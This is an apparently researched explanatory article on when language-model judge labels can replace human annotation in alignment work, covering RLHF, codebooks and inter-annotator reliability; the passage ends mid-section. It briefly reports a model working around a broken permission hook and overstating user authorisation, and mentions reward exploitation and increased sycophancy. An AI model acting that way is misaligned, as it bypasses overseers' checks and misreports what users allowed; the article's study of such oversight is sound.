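# When machine-generated labels can stand in for human judgment in alignment datasets

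## What alignment labels are and how models produce them

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of that work relies on labels, which are recorded judgments about what a system wrote or did. A label might record that one answer is better than another, or that a reply is harmful. Developers use labels to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to check how the trained models behave.

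An annotator is whoever assigns a label. At first annotators were people, often crowd workers hired through online platforms. Since 2022 developers have given a growing share of the work to language models. A machine label is one that a language model assigns in a person's place, and a judge model is a model that developers prompt or train to assign such labels. Developers use machine labels partly to save money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Whether they are good enough to replace human labels depends on the kind of label and how the developer uses it.

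### Three kinds of label

A preference label records which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbot answers. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, so it doesn't show whether the annotator preferred the answer for its accuracy, its length or its advice to check a recent source.

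A harm label records whether, or how far, a text is harmful or breaks a content policy. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who wants to break into a neighbour's wifi. The model's reply recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The app doesn't exist, so the reply is a borderline case. An annotator judging whether the reply encourages a crime will call it harmful, but one judging whether it gives usable help may not. Annotators can also grade harm. In related experiments, crowd workers tried to bait a model into harmful statements and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Bai and colleagues caution that workers may differ in how they use such a scale.

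An oversight label is a verdict on an AI system's conduct or work. The item being labelled is often an agent transcript, which records the actions a model took to carry out a task, such as running commands and editing files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases from the company's internal use in which the model worked around a broken permission hook (software that checks whether an agent may take an action). Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised. To label such a transcript, an annotator has to find the relevant step, establish what the user actually authorised, and decide whether bypassing a faulty check counts as misconduct when the aim was to finish the user's task.

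These kinds can overlap. Someone who records which of two replies is less harmful has produced a preference label about harm, and Constitutional AI relies on labels of this form.

### How preference labels enter training

Preference labels usually shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number.

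Annotators supply no scores, only choices. To get from one to the other, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other answer and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula.

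Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. Reward scores can therefore be used to rank the answers to a prompt, but not to tell whether the best one is acceptable. The formula also gives a reversed label a lot of weight. If the reward model already scores one answer two points above the other, a label that agrees with this ranking adds 0.13 to the quantity that training minimises (the negative logarithm of the label's probability), while a label that contradicts it adds 2.13.

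The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a copy from before this stage. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ in the answers they are likely to give, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, training may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving the answers. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). With either method, an annotator's mistakes become part of the standard the model is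 trained to meet.

### How a judge model returns a label

A judge model needs a prompt that contains the item and a rule for judging it. Bai and colleagues supplied a conversation, a written principle and two candidate replies marked A and B, and ended the prompt just before the choice. One of their 16 principles was to choose the less harmful reply, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. They used the model's probabilities of continuing with each option as a soft label, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which preserves some of the model's uncertainty. They drew a principle at random for each comparison because using the same one throughout gave a less robust reward model.

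Lee and colleagues wrote prompts with an introduction to the task, sometimes a few worked examples, the item itself and a closing phrase to prompt a choice. The more detailed introductions resembled a codebook, the written definitions and rules that human annotators are given to apply. The team found that the order of the two answers could affect the result, especially with smaller judge models, so they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities. An answer that received a probability of 0.8 when shown first and 0.4 when shown second would get a label of 0.6.

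Developers can also have the judge model write out its reasoning before it chooses. Once the model has argued for A, it puts nearly all the probability in its soft label on A, even if the case was close. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. Without that limit, the models they trained on the labels produced more extreme responses.

A judge model can also score a single answer. In one set-up, Lee and colleagues had the judge rate an answer from 1 to 10. The score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. A judge that put half its probability on 7 and half on 8 would produce a score of 7.5. The team rescaled this score and used it directly as the reward, without a separate reward model.

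For agent transcripts, the output is often more structured. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the judge model one criterion and a full transcript, and allows three verdicts: satisfied, violated or not applicable. The judge must add a one-sentence reason and, for a violation, the step number and an exact copy of the offending action. It must not guess whether the agent ultimately succeeded. A person can check this kind of verdict against the transcript much more easily than a bare probability.

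### From Constitutional AI to current practice

Researchers at Anthropic introduced machine labels to this kind of training with Constitutional AI, published in December 2022. Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and had a model produce all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They did not isolate the effect of replacing human labels with machine ones. Lee and colleagues at Google made that comparison in 2023 and found broadly similar results for the two.

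Developers' papers from 2025 and 2026 show machine labels in routine use. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes about 260,000 preference prompts for the chat version of the institute's model. A GPT model judged some of the answer pairs. For others, the institute used no judge and took a large model's answer as the better one and a much smaller model's answer as the worse. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a judge model scored open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1.

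NVIDIA combines human and machine labels. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a judge model on human preference data and a set of synthetic safety examples, then used the judge to train the chat model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a judge that compares every pair of answers to each prompt. Sixteen answers would make 120 pairs, far more than human annotators could compare during training. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA still uses the name RLHF for a stage in which the reward is the average of a judge model's scores on several criteria, so readers can no longer tell from the name who assigned the labels.

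The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further. For tasks that are hard to verify automatically, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the separate reward model and having the model in training act as the judge, using rubrics (lists of written criteria). DeepSeek reports needing "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), lists further examples, including Kimi K2 and the medical model Baichuan M2. By November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) described reinforcement learning on "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards" as a standard stage of training. Not all of those rewards are machine labels, since a program that runs tests on code involves no judge model.

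This evidence comes mainly from developers who release their models for download and publish their methods, so it is a weaker guide to companies that do neither. Anthropic, for example, still uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Even when a judge model assigns every label, people may have written its rubric or labelled its training data.

### Training, measuring and acting on a single case

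The same label can serve as a training target, as part of a measurement, or as a trigger for action on a single case. Different errors matter for each use. If 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a judge model misses 20 of these and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, its estimate of the harmful rate is still correct, but 40 replies have the wrong label.

If the developer only wants to know the rate of harmful replies, the judge's labels give 10 per cent, which is right even though 40 labels are wrong, because the errors cancel out. Much safety testing is measurement of this kind. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises an audit in which one Anthropic model probes the model under test in 2,300 sessions and a separate judge model scores it on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. Errors seldom cancel out like this when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic found the permission workarounds described above,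 and a few related behaviours, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless completion in a thousand would report a rate ten times as high from false alarms alone.

If each label triggers an action, all 40 errors matter, because the system lets 20 harmful replies through and blocks 20 harmless ones. A developer can trade one kind of error for the other by making the system stricter or more lenient. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepts that its classifiers will block some benign or borderline uses.

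Errors matter most in training when they follow a pattern, because scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. If the 20 wrongly flagged replies were all frank answers to medical questions, training would push the model away from frank medical answers. Bai and colleagues saw that training for too long against a reward model built partly on machine labels made models overly harsh, or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A labelling method can also teach habits that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user, more than doubled after preference training. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced a lower rate than training on the pairs without a judge.

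Developers do not always keep these uses separate. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a reward model, whose scores feed an optimiser, from a fixed judge used only for measurement. However, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that rubrics have moved from evaluation into training rewards. A rubric that gave sound benchmark scores would need rechecking after such a move, because a model trained on it will tend to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out.

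### Reliability, validity and the social sciences

In measurement research, reliability is how far independent annotators who apply the same codebook reach the same labels, and researchers often express it as a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha. Validity is how far the labels capture the concept they are meant to measure. Both human and machine labels can be reliable without being valid. Before Constitutional AI, the same research group had asked crowd workers simply to choose the more harmless of two replies. Bai and colleagues later concluded that this instruction had probably produced a lot of data favouring evasive replies, such as a flat refusal to answer. Even if the workers had agreed on every pair, their labels would not have captured what the developer wanted, which was a model that declines harmful requests and explains why.

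Political scientists and communication researchers have worked with these problems for decades. In a method known as content analysis, annotators called coders label news articles, speeches and party programmes using written rules, or a codebook. Typically, several coders label the same texts independently, and the researchers report how far the coders agreed before drawing conclusions from the labels. These fields have also tested language models as coders, often on texts that already had a codebook and human labels for comparison. Alignment researchers have drawn on this work from early on. Lee and colleagues cited a 2023 paper by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues as a reason to think machine preference labels might work. The comparison is closest where labels serve as measurements, because labels used in training change the model, while a coder's labels leave a newspaper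 article as it was.

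## Stating whose judgment the label stands for

A label can only be correct relative to some standard, so a developer has to choose the standard before testing any model. Suppose a user has taken an antidepressant for two years, feels well and asks a chatbot how to stop. Answer A gives a schedule for lowering the dose over several weeks. Answer B gives no schedule and tells the user to speak to the prescribing doctor. An annotator must pick the better answer. The correct pick might be the answer the developer would choose, the medically safer one, or the one the public would want chatbots to give. A judge model could match one of these standards but not the others.

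### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Its designers wrote in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

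When annotators' only job is to reproduce the designers' judgment, accuracy alone can justify replacing them with a model. To check accuracy, the developer needs a set of cases, including hard ones, that the designers have labelled themselves. OpenAI's annotators could also take difficult cases to the designers in a shared chat room. A judge model that must return A or B will do so even if company policy doesn't cover the subject, such as antidepressants, so the developer needs another way to find such gaps.

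When labels serve as evidence, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know. Sometimes this is a fact, such as whether the schedule in answer A is safe. The annotators then need expertise, and the reference labels should come from clinicians or clinical research. Accuracy can again be enough, and a model might do better than the people it replaces. But several human annotators can also offset one another's mistakes. If five annotators are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If a judge model is also right 70 per cent of the time but repeats its mistakes, the majority of five of its labels will still be right only 70 per cent of the time. A developer replacing a panel should therefore compare the model with the panel's majority, not with a typical member.

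Annotators can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether people would find answer B dismissive. If 60 per cent would and 40 per cent would not, that split is the correct label, and Coyne considers a single yes or no inappropriate. Accuracy can justify replacing these annotators with a model only if accuracy means predicting the split in the right population. A judge model that always gave the majority view would look accurate on most measures but leave out the minority on every item.

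When annotators act as an authority, their choices count because of who they are. They settle a question on which reasonable people disagree, somewhat as a legislature does. One such question might be whether chatbots should give dosing schedules to people who haven't seen a doctor. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no such authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to follow their decisions.

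Even if a model could predict every vote of such a panel, accuracy alone couldn't justify replacing people in this role, just as a perfect opinion poll doesn't make an election unnecessary. The developer can instead leave the decision to the panel and use a model to apply it. In Coyne's description of Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles, and a model extends the group's judgment to individual answers. The panel then takes the designers' place, so it should be able to check and overrule the model's labels.

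Few labelling projects meet the conditions for authority, so replacing ordinary crowd workers usually takes no authority from anyone. The danger is that a developer presents labels as the public's decision when its own staff wrote the rules and removed annotators who disagreed. Coyne warns that this can make the developer seem less responsible for the results than it is.

A single answer can raise several of these questions, and Coyne recommends labelling them separately. Clinicians could judge the schedule, the developer could decide the tone, and a survey could show whether users find answer B dismissive. Vague instructions mix these roles. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether they should apply company policy, their own views or the public's. If a judge model agrees with 80 per cent of such labels, the figure doesn't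 show whose judgment the model has matched.

### From concept to label

Once the developer has decided whose judgment counts, it has to turn that judgment into instructions. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels between an idea and a recorded result:

- The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a word such as "harmful".
- The systematized concept is the specific definition that a group of researchers adopts.
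- Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, which in labelling means the codebook.
- Scores are the results, which here are the labels.

For the antidepressant question, the background concept of harmful advice might include physical injury, damage to trust in doctors, and keeping information from an adult who needs it. A developer could narrow this to advice that raises the reader's risk of serious physical injury. The codebook would then contain rules such as marking a reply harmful if it recommends stopping the drug at once. Adcock and Collier separate disputes about the concept from disputes about measurement. By that distinction, someone who thinks the rule misses dangerous replies is questioning the measurement. No test of the labels will settle whether refusing to help is also harmful, because that is a disagreement about the definition.

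The first link fails if nobody writes the definition. A judge model asked only "Is this harmful?" has to rely on whatever general sense of the word it learned in training. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives an example from political science. One project that counts protests in the United States includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while CAMEO, a widely used coding scheme, excludes them. A model told only to find protests can't satisfy both. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the four levels to generative AI, adds that a written definition lets more people take part in the debate. A patient group could comment on a definition of harmful advice much more easily than on a classifier.

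At the second link, the codebook may fail to express a sound definition. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) found this problem in his own earlier results. Teams of three AI agents planned a trip, and one agent's instructions named the wrong destination. When the agents could read each other's full output, the rate of statements that a judge model scored as false rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues had taken this as a sign that the error was spreading. But the judge had been told to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also flagged agents that correctly reported a teammate's mistake.

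Three other judge models then relabelled the outputs, separating what each agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. On assertions alone, the difference was −0.02, which is not distinguishable from zero. Under the old rule, the same three models' labels still showed an increase of 0.20, so a better judge would not have solved the problem. Human checks of the new labels are pending, and the result comes from a single experimental set-up. The same mistake is easy to make with medical advice, where a rule to flag any reply that mentions abruptly stopping an antidepressant would also flag replies that warn against it.

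The third link fails when the codebook is right but the model doesn't follow it. In one test, Halterman and Keith replaced label names with placeholders such as LABEL_1. In another, they swapped the names so that each appeared with a different label's definition. A model that followed the definitions would still have labelled the texts correctly, but the two small open models they used did worse in both tests.

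In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of a codebook's entries without changing any definition. Across four open models, 21.2 per cent of labels changed. Accuracy barely changed (0.619 to 0.625) because the new labels helped about as often as they hurt. Clearer codebooks improve machine labels, but a good accuracy score doesn't prove that the model is applying the rules. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better, and the study didn't give human coders the same test.

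A judge model can also be stable because it does not respond to changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judge models on edited scientific claims, with cutoffs adjusted so that all were about equally stable. Some edits changed only the style, while others made the claim go further beyond its evidence, as human annotators confirmed. The verdict stayed the same after 94.5 per cent of the style edits, as it should, but changed after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that altered the claim. A developer could run a similar test on answer A by changing "over several weeks" to "over several days" and checking whether the harm label changes.

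### Responses that express no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human annotators often have no judgment for a label to record. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave nearly random answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues call such responses non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from artifacts, such as ratings by someone who misread the task.

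Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave ratings out of 100. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same annotator had judged nearly the same item twice. In 136 of these pairs, or 20 per cent, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, reply and model were identical, and the team classified these by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine but unsettled view. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

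These findings show that such responses exist, but not how common they are in preference data. The team classified only cases that were already inconsistent, and had to use its own judgment about whether an item gave anyone a reason to hold a preference. A rating out of 100 can also drift in a way that a choice between two answers can't.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks. A developer can show the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the two answers, or compare a person's answers to different items that involve the same value. For the first check, an annotator's score is the share of repeated items that received about the same response:

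$$\mathrm{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\mathrm{rep}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\mathrm{rep}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,c_1)-r_a(x,c_2)| \le t\,\big]$$

Here $X_{\mathrm{rep}}$ is the set of repeated items, $r_a(x,c_1)$ and $r_a(x,c_2)$ are annotator $a$'s two responses to item $x$, and $t$ is the allowed difference, such as 15 points. The bracketed term is 1 if the two responses are within $t$ of each other and 0 otherwise. The checks won't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring", because that annotator's responses will be consistent. They also can't show that a machine label reflects a human preference. A judge model might rate the reply to "Hello" at 80 every time, even if no person has a view about it.

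Defenders of current practice can answer that training doesn't need every choice to be meaningful. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators have a view about the antidepressant answers and choose A four times out of five, while the rest choose at random. A still wins 68 per cent of the comparisons. With enough labels, a reward model will learn the right order, although the Bradley-Terry formula will put A ahead by 0.75 points instead of the 1.39 it would give if only the annotators with a view were counted. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this argument, agreeing that someone who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference worth learning.

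Ghafouri and colleagues object that some inconsistency skews ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Collecting more labels from the same pool wouldn't correct a shift like this. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They also haven't shown that filtering annotators produces a better reward model. The defence therefore applies to random noise, but not to a tendency that many annotators share for a bad reason, such as favouring the answer they see first.

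### What to write down before labelling

A developer should write the specification before anyone assigns a label, because it is tempting to adjust a definition afterwards to suit whatever the model does well. Rodrigues, for example, decided what he would conclude from each possible outcome before running the new judges. A specification for a harm label on the antidepressant answers might look like this:

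| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept | Following the reply would raise the reader's risk of serious physical injury. Tone and helpfulness have separate labels. |
| Population whose judgment counts | Doctors and pharmacists, as evidence about a fact. |
| Codebook | Mark a reply harmful if it recommends stopping at once. Do not mark a reply that mentions this advice to warn against it. If both verdicts are reasonable, select both. |
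| Intended use | Blocking individual replies before the user sees them. |
| Costlier error | Missing a dangerous reply, which the developer considers four times as bad as blocking a safe one. |

The option to select both verdicts follows *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025). If annotators may choose only one verdict, the developer can't tell a firm judgment from an arbitrary pick between two reasonable verdicts. In a test with five commercial models that rated toxic comments, the judge the team selected with the usual validation method performed 34 per cent worse than the one they selected after allowing for this ambiguity.

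The last two entries determine how sure the developer must be that a reply is harmful before blocking it. Guerdan and colleagues describe this cutoff as a policy decision. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, blocking is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm, $p$, satisfies $4p > 1-p$, or $p > 0.2$. The developer would then block a reply with a 35 per cent chance of being harmful, although it would pass under the common cutoff of 0.5.

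This cutoff suits only the stated use. If the developer later used the same blocking decisions to report how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice, the low cutoff would probably make the figure too high.

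## Measuring how far human annotators agree

A codebook for harmful medical advice is useful only if different people reach the same labels when they apply it. A developer should check this before testing any model. If two pharmacists often disagree about which replies are dangerous, a judge model that matches one of them will often differ from the other, and its score will depend on whose labels serve as the reference.

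The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which both annotators chose the same label. But annotators can often agree by chance. If each marks one reply in ten as harmful, at random, they will agree on about 82 per cent of replies, mostly because both chose "safe". Reliability coefficients try to correct for chance agreement. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), Krippendorff's alpha dominates in communication research and Cohen's kappa in most other fields.

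### How to calculate alpha

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines the coefficient as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the labels had nothing to do with the items. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they disagree as often as chance would produce.

Suppose two annotators label 100 replies. They agree that 45 are harmful and 45 are safe. They disagree on the other 10, and each annotator labels five of those harmful.

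1. The observed disagreement is 10 out of 100, or 0.10.
2. To find the expected disagreement, pool all 200 labels and ignore which reply each came from. The pool has 100 "harmful" and 100 "safe" labels. Two labels drawn from it at random will differ with probability 2 × (100/200) × (100/199), or 0.503.
3. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.503, or about 0.80.

In a second sample of 100 replies, the annotators agree that 5 are harmful and 85 are safe, and again disagree on 10, with each annotator calling five of those harmful. Raw agreement is still 90 per cent. But the pool now has only 20 "harmful" labels and 180 "safe" ones, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (20/200) × (180/199), or 0.181. Alpha falls to 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45.

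The general formula covers more annotators, missing labels and graded scales:

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} o_{ck}\,\delta^2_{ck} \qquad\qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} n_c\, n_k\,\delta^2_{ck}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels that can be paired with another label on the same item, and $n_c$ is how many of them are label $c$. The term $o_{ck}$ counts how often labels $c$ and $k$ occur together on an item, and $\delta^2_{ck}$ is the weight given to the difference between them. For unordered categories, the weight is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't.

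With several annotators, the calculation compares every pair of labels on an item, in both orders, and divides the counts of matches and mismatches by one less than the item's number of labels. If three annotators label a reply "harmful", "harmful" and "safe", four of the six ordered pairs are mismatches and two are matches. Dividing by two gives two mismatches and one match. These add up to three, the number of labels, which keeps a reply with many annotators from having too much influence on the result.

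An annotator who skipped a reply adds no pairs of labels for it, and a reply with only one label is excluded. In Krippendorff's example, four people judged 12 items, but seven of the 48 possible labels were missing and another was the only one for its item. The other 40 were enough to calculate alpha. This makes alpha convenient for large labelling projects, where few annotators see every item.

Graded labels need weights that grow with the size of the disagreement. The distance between two ranks is half the number of labels at those two ranks, plus all the labels at any ranks between them. In the same example, the annotators used rank 1 nine times, rank 2 thirteen times and rank 3 ten times. The distance from 1 to 2 is 4.5 + 6.5 = 11, and the distance from 1 to 3 is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5. These distances are then squared, so a disagreement of two ranks counts about four times as much as a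 disagreement of one.

Measured agreement can change a great deal depending on how the rating scale is treated. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) uses an example in which five people rated how the tone of 40 newspaper articles about an election portrayed the challenger, from 0 (a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner). Alpha was 0.48 with the ratings treated as unrelated categories and 0.76 with them treated as ranks, because most disagreements were only one step apart. A developer should decide how to treat the scale in advance, since it would be easy to pick the higher figure afterwards.

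### Rare harms and the dispute over chance

In real use, harmful replies are often much rarer than one in ten. The table below shows how this rarity affects measured agreement between two hypothetical annotators. Each mislabels 5 per cent of harmful replies and 5 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The table also includes AC1, an alternative coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet.

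| Replies that are truly harmful | Raw agreement | Alpha | AC1 | "Harmful" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

AC1 differs from alpha in how it estimates agreement by chance. For two categories,

$$AC_1 = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = 2p(1-p)$$

where $A_o$ is raw agreement and $p$ is the share of all labels that are "harmful". In the second sample above, $p$ is 0.1, so AC1 assumes that chance would produce agreement on 18 per cent of replies. Alpha in effect assumes 82 per cent. AC1 for that sample is 0.88, almost twice the alpha of 0.45. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, describe AC1 as robust when one category is rare but warn that it may overestimate reliability when the categories are balanced.

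Critics of alpha think its account of chance is unrealistic. Zhao (2011), in *When to use Scott's π or Krippendorff's α, if ever?*, argues that alpha suits only annotators who first fill a fixed quota for each category and then label by chance as much as they can. In the second sample, the annotators would have settled on a total of 20 "harmful" labels and then scattered them among the replies. Real annotators read the replies, and probably guess only when a case is hard. Zhao, Liu and Deng, in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, extended the criticism to 22 coefficients and concluded that all of them rest on unrealistic assumptions, and alpha on more than any other.

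Krippendorff replied that most of these supposed paradoxes came from "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". The critics answered in *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* that he had redefined reliability, and that this redefinition undermined the case for alpha. The underlying disagreement is about what the zero point should mean. For Hayes and Krippendorff, zero means that labels have no statistical relationship to the items, which doesn't require assuming that annotators actually guess. On this view, two people who call nearly everything safe have given little evidence that they can recognise a harmful reply, however often they agree.

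The table supports Krippendorff's view if the developer plans to act on the labels. When only 1 per cent of replies are harmful, 84 per cent of the "harmful" labels are wrong. Alpha falls as this share grows, while AC1 rises. But the critics are right that a low alpha doesn't prove the annotators were careless, because their error rate is the same in every row. A developer who retrains the annotators after seeing an alpha of 0.14 may be trying to fix a low score caused mostly by the rarity of harm.

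No single coefficient answers both questions, and coefficients can differ widely. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* cites a 2018 comparison in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same data. It is safer to publish the counts, along with alpha and the agreement on the rare label. When one annotator said "harmful", the other agreed 90 per cent of the time in the first sample and 50 per cent in the second.

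The counts also show the direction of the disagreements, which alpha does not reflect. If one annotator had said "harmful" in all 10 disputed cases in the second sample, alpha would still be 0.45, even though that annotator would clearly be stricter than the other. Cohen's kappa would even rise, from 0.44 to 0.46, because it estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own rate of using a label. Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa as a measure of reliability partly for this reason.

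A developer might try to avoid the problem by adding harmful replies until they make up half the sample. This is a good way to find out which harmful replies cause disagreement, but an alpha of 0.81 from such a sample doesn't apply to ordinary traffic in which 1 per cent of replies are harmful. Hayes and Krippendorff require a random or nearly random sample of the data that the labels will describe.

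### Thresholds and the conditions attached to them

Researchers customarily rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.800 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800. Practice varies, however, and Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023), in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, report benchmarks from 0.60 to 0.90.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 reliability threshold to a comment in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. Carletta helped bring the threshold into computational linguistics in 1996, and researchers there applied it to kappa and to training data. Krippendorff's comment was about neither, and it assumed that disagreements were random.

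An alpha from a sample is also an estimate. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping: drawing new samples at random from the pairs of labels already collected and recalculating alpha each time. With 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form a confidence interval. For the newspaper ratings, alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. There was about a 1 per cent chance that the true value was below 0.70 and a 95 per cent chance that it was below 0.80, so those ratings would support only tentative conclusions.

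Rare labels make the interval much wider. A standard approximation puts it at about 0.68 to 0.92 for the first sample of 100 replies and about 0.16 to 0.73 for the second. The second sample is too small to show whether the codebook is nearly useless or tolerable.

The thresholds also assume that the annotators worked in a particular way. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, requires them to work separately, using only a shared set of written instructions. Their qualifications must be common enough that others could replace them, and the researchers must document any training. Two annotators may not be enough to represent everyone who will rely on the labels. He warns that agreement will be deceptively high if the annotators are close acquaintances, have a stake in the result, discuss how to read the instructions or settle doubtful cases together.

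These rules conflict with some common practices in alignment work. For InstructGPT, OpenAI preferred annotators who agreed with the designers and gave them a shared chat room for difficult cases. These may have been sensible ways to extend the designers' judgment, but they would also raise agreement above what a new team could reach with the written instructions alone. A judge model that receives only those instructions has the same disadvantage as the new team.

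### What an alpha of 0.8 does for a trained classifier

Oschatz and colleagues tested whether the customary threshold is high enough when the labels will train a classifier. Because nobody can directly observe the true labels of real texts, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly generates artificial data whose true labels are known. In each run, 20 per cent of the documents truly belonged to the target category. Five simulated annotators labelled them using three features of each document, and a simple statistical model then learned from their labels.

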